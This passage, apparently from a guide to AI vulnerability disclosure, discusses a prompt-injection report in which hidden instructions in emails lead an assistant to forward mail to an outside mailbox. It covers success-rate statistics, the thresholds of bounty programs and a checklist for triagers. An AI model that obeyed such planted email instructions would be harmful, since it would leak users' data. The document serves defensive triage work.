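| Disclosure | The researcher has not published the finding or told anyone else. |

The comparison trials are worth the extra two hours. If the hidden instructions made no difference, there would be only about a 1% chance that all 12 successes would fall among the 50 attack trials.

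Few forms cover AI use or whether the flaw is already public. Piao and colleagues found a policy that requires researchers to disclose any use of AI in writing a report. Companies and coordinators told Longpre's team that to set priorities they need to know whether a flaw is already public, but of the forms surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's include that question.

This report would fail OpenAI's 50% rule, because the estimated success rate is 24% and the upper end of the interval is only 37%. A triager could reject it based on the researcher's own figures, without replaying the attack. If the same report contained only a video, and the triager tried the attack twice, there would be a 42% chance of at least one success, which would meet the 50% threshold. A program that sets a threshold without asking for a count therefore gives researchers a reason to leave the count out.

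The researcher could look for a stronger wording and measure it in new trials, or measure the three-email version. The original trials give an estimate of 56% for that version, but the interval runs from 37% to 75%, so it would need 50 trials of its own. The report should state that each trial includes three emails. Rewriting 12 of 50 as "reproduces reliably" would be dishonest, and the first few replays would probably show that the claim is false.

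The other companies' rules set no such number. Anthropic's triager would have to reproduce the attack from the steps in the report. Google lists data theft as a category and pays up to $15,000 for it in its main products. At Microsoft, the reward could depend on whether staff accept an attack that works one time in four as "Complete".

### A checklist for the triager

The checklist follows the order of the specimen. It puts the cheap checks before the replays.

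1. Read the harm and the boundary. If another team handles this kind of flaw, forward the report with its original date.
2. If the program has a minimum success rate, compare it with the reported interval. Ask for more trials if the interval includes the minimum.
3. Look up several conversation IDs, including some failures. Check that the assistant's calls to the forwarding tool match the arrival times in the outside mailbox.
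4. Set up an account with the same subscription, settings and messages. Record any difference, including a newer product version.
5. Set the maximum number of replays from the lower end of the interval. For 14%, that is 20.
6. Run up to five replays, and stop at the first one that meets the report's definition of success.
7. If all five fail, send the researcher a description of the setup and ask what differs. Correct any difference, then run up to 15 more, again stopping at the first success.
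8. If all 20 fail, try the researcher's own test account or the secret-phrase test. If the log already proves that the mail left the account, investigate what has changed instead of closing the report.
9. Compare a confirmed finding with earlier reports by entry point and action before calling it a duplicate.
10. In the ruling, state the number of replays, the dates, the version and the type of account. If the report closes, say what evidence would reopen it.

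A triager will rarely reach the limit of 20 replays with a real finding. If the attack works 24% of the time, the triager will run about four replays on average, or 25 minutes of testing, and will miss it only 0.4% of the time. A false report would take all 20 replays and two hours, so the log check comes first.

If the triager corrects a setting after the first five replays, those five are weak evidence about the attack, and the triager should start a new count of 20 with the corrected setup. One restart is enough unless the log supports a researcher's claim that the setup still differs. Without that limit, the researcher could keep the report open indefinitely by suggesting more differences.

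A single successful replay confirms that the effect occurs, but not that it occurs 24% of the time. A triager who stops after a success on the second replay should not record a success rate of 50%. The program can use the researcher's 12 successes in 50 attempts to rate severity if the log supports that figure, and later as the baseline for testing a fix.
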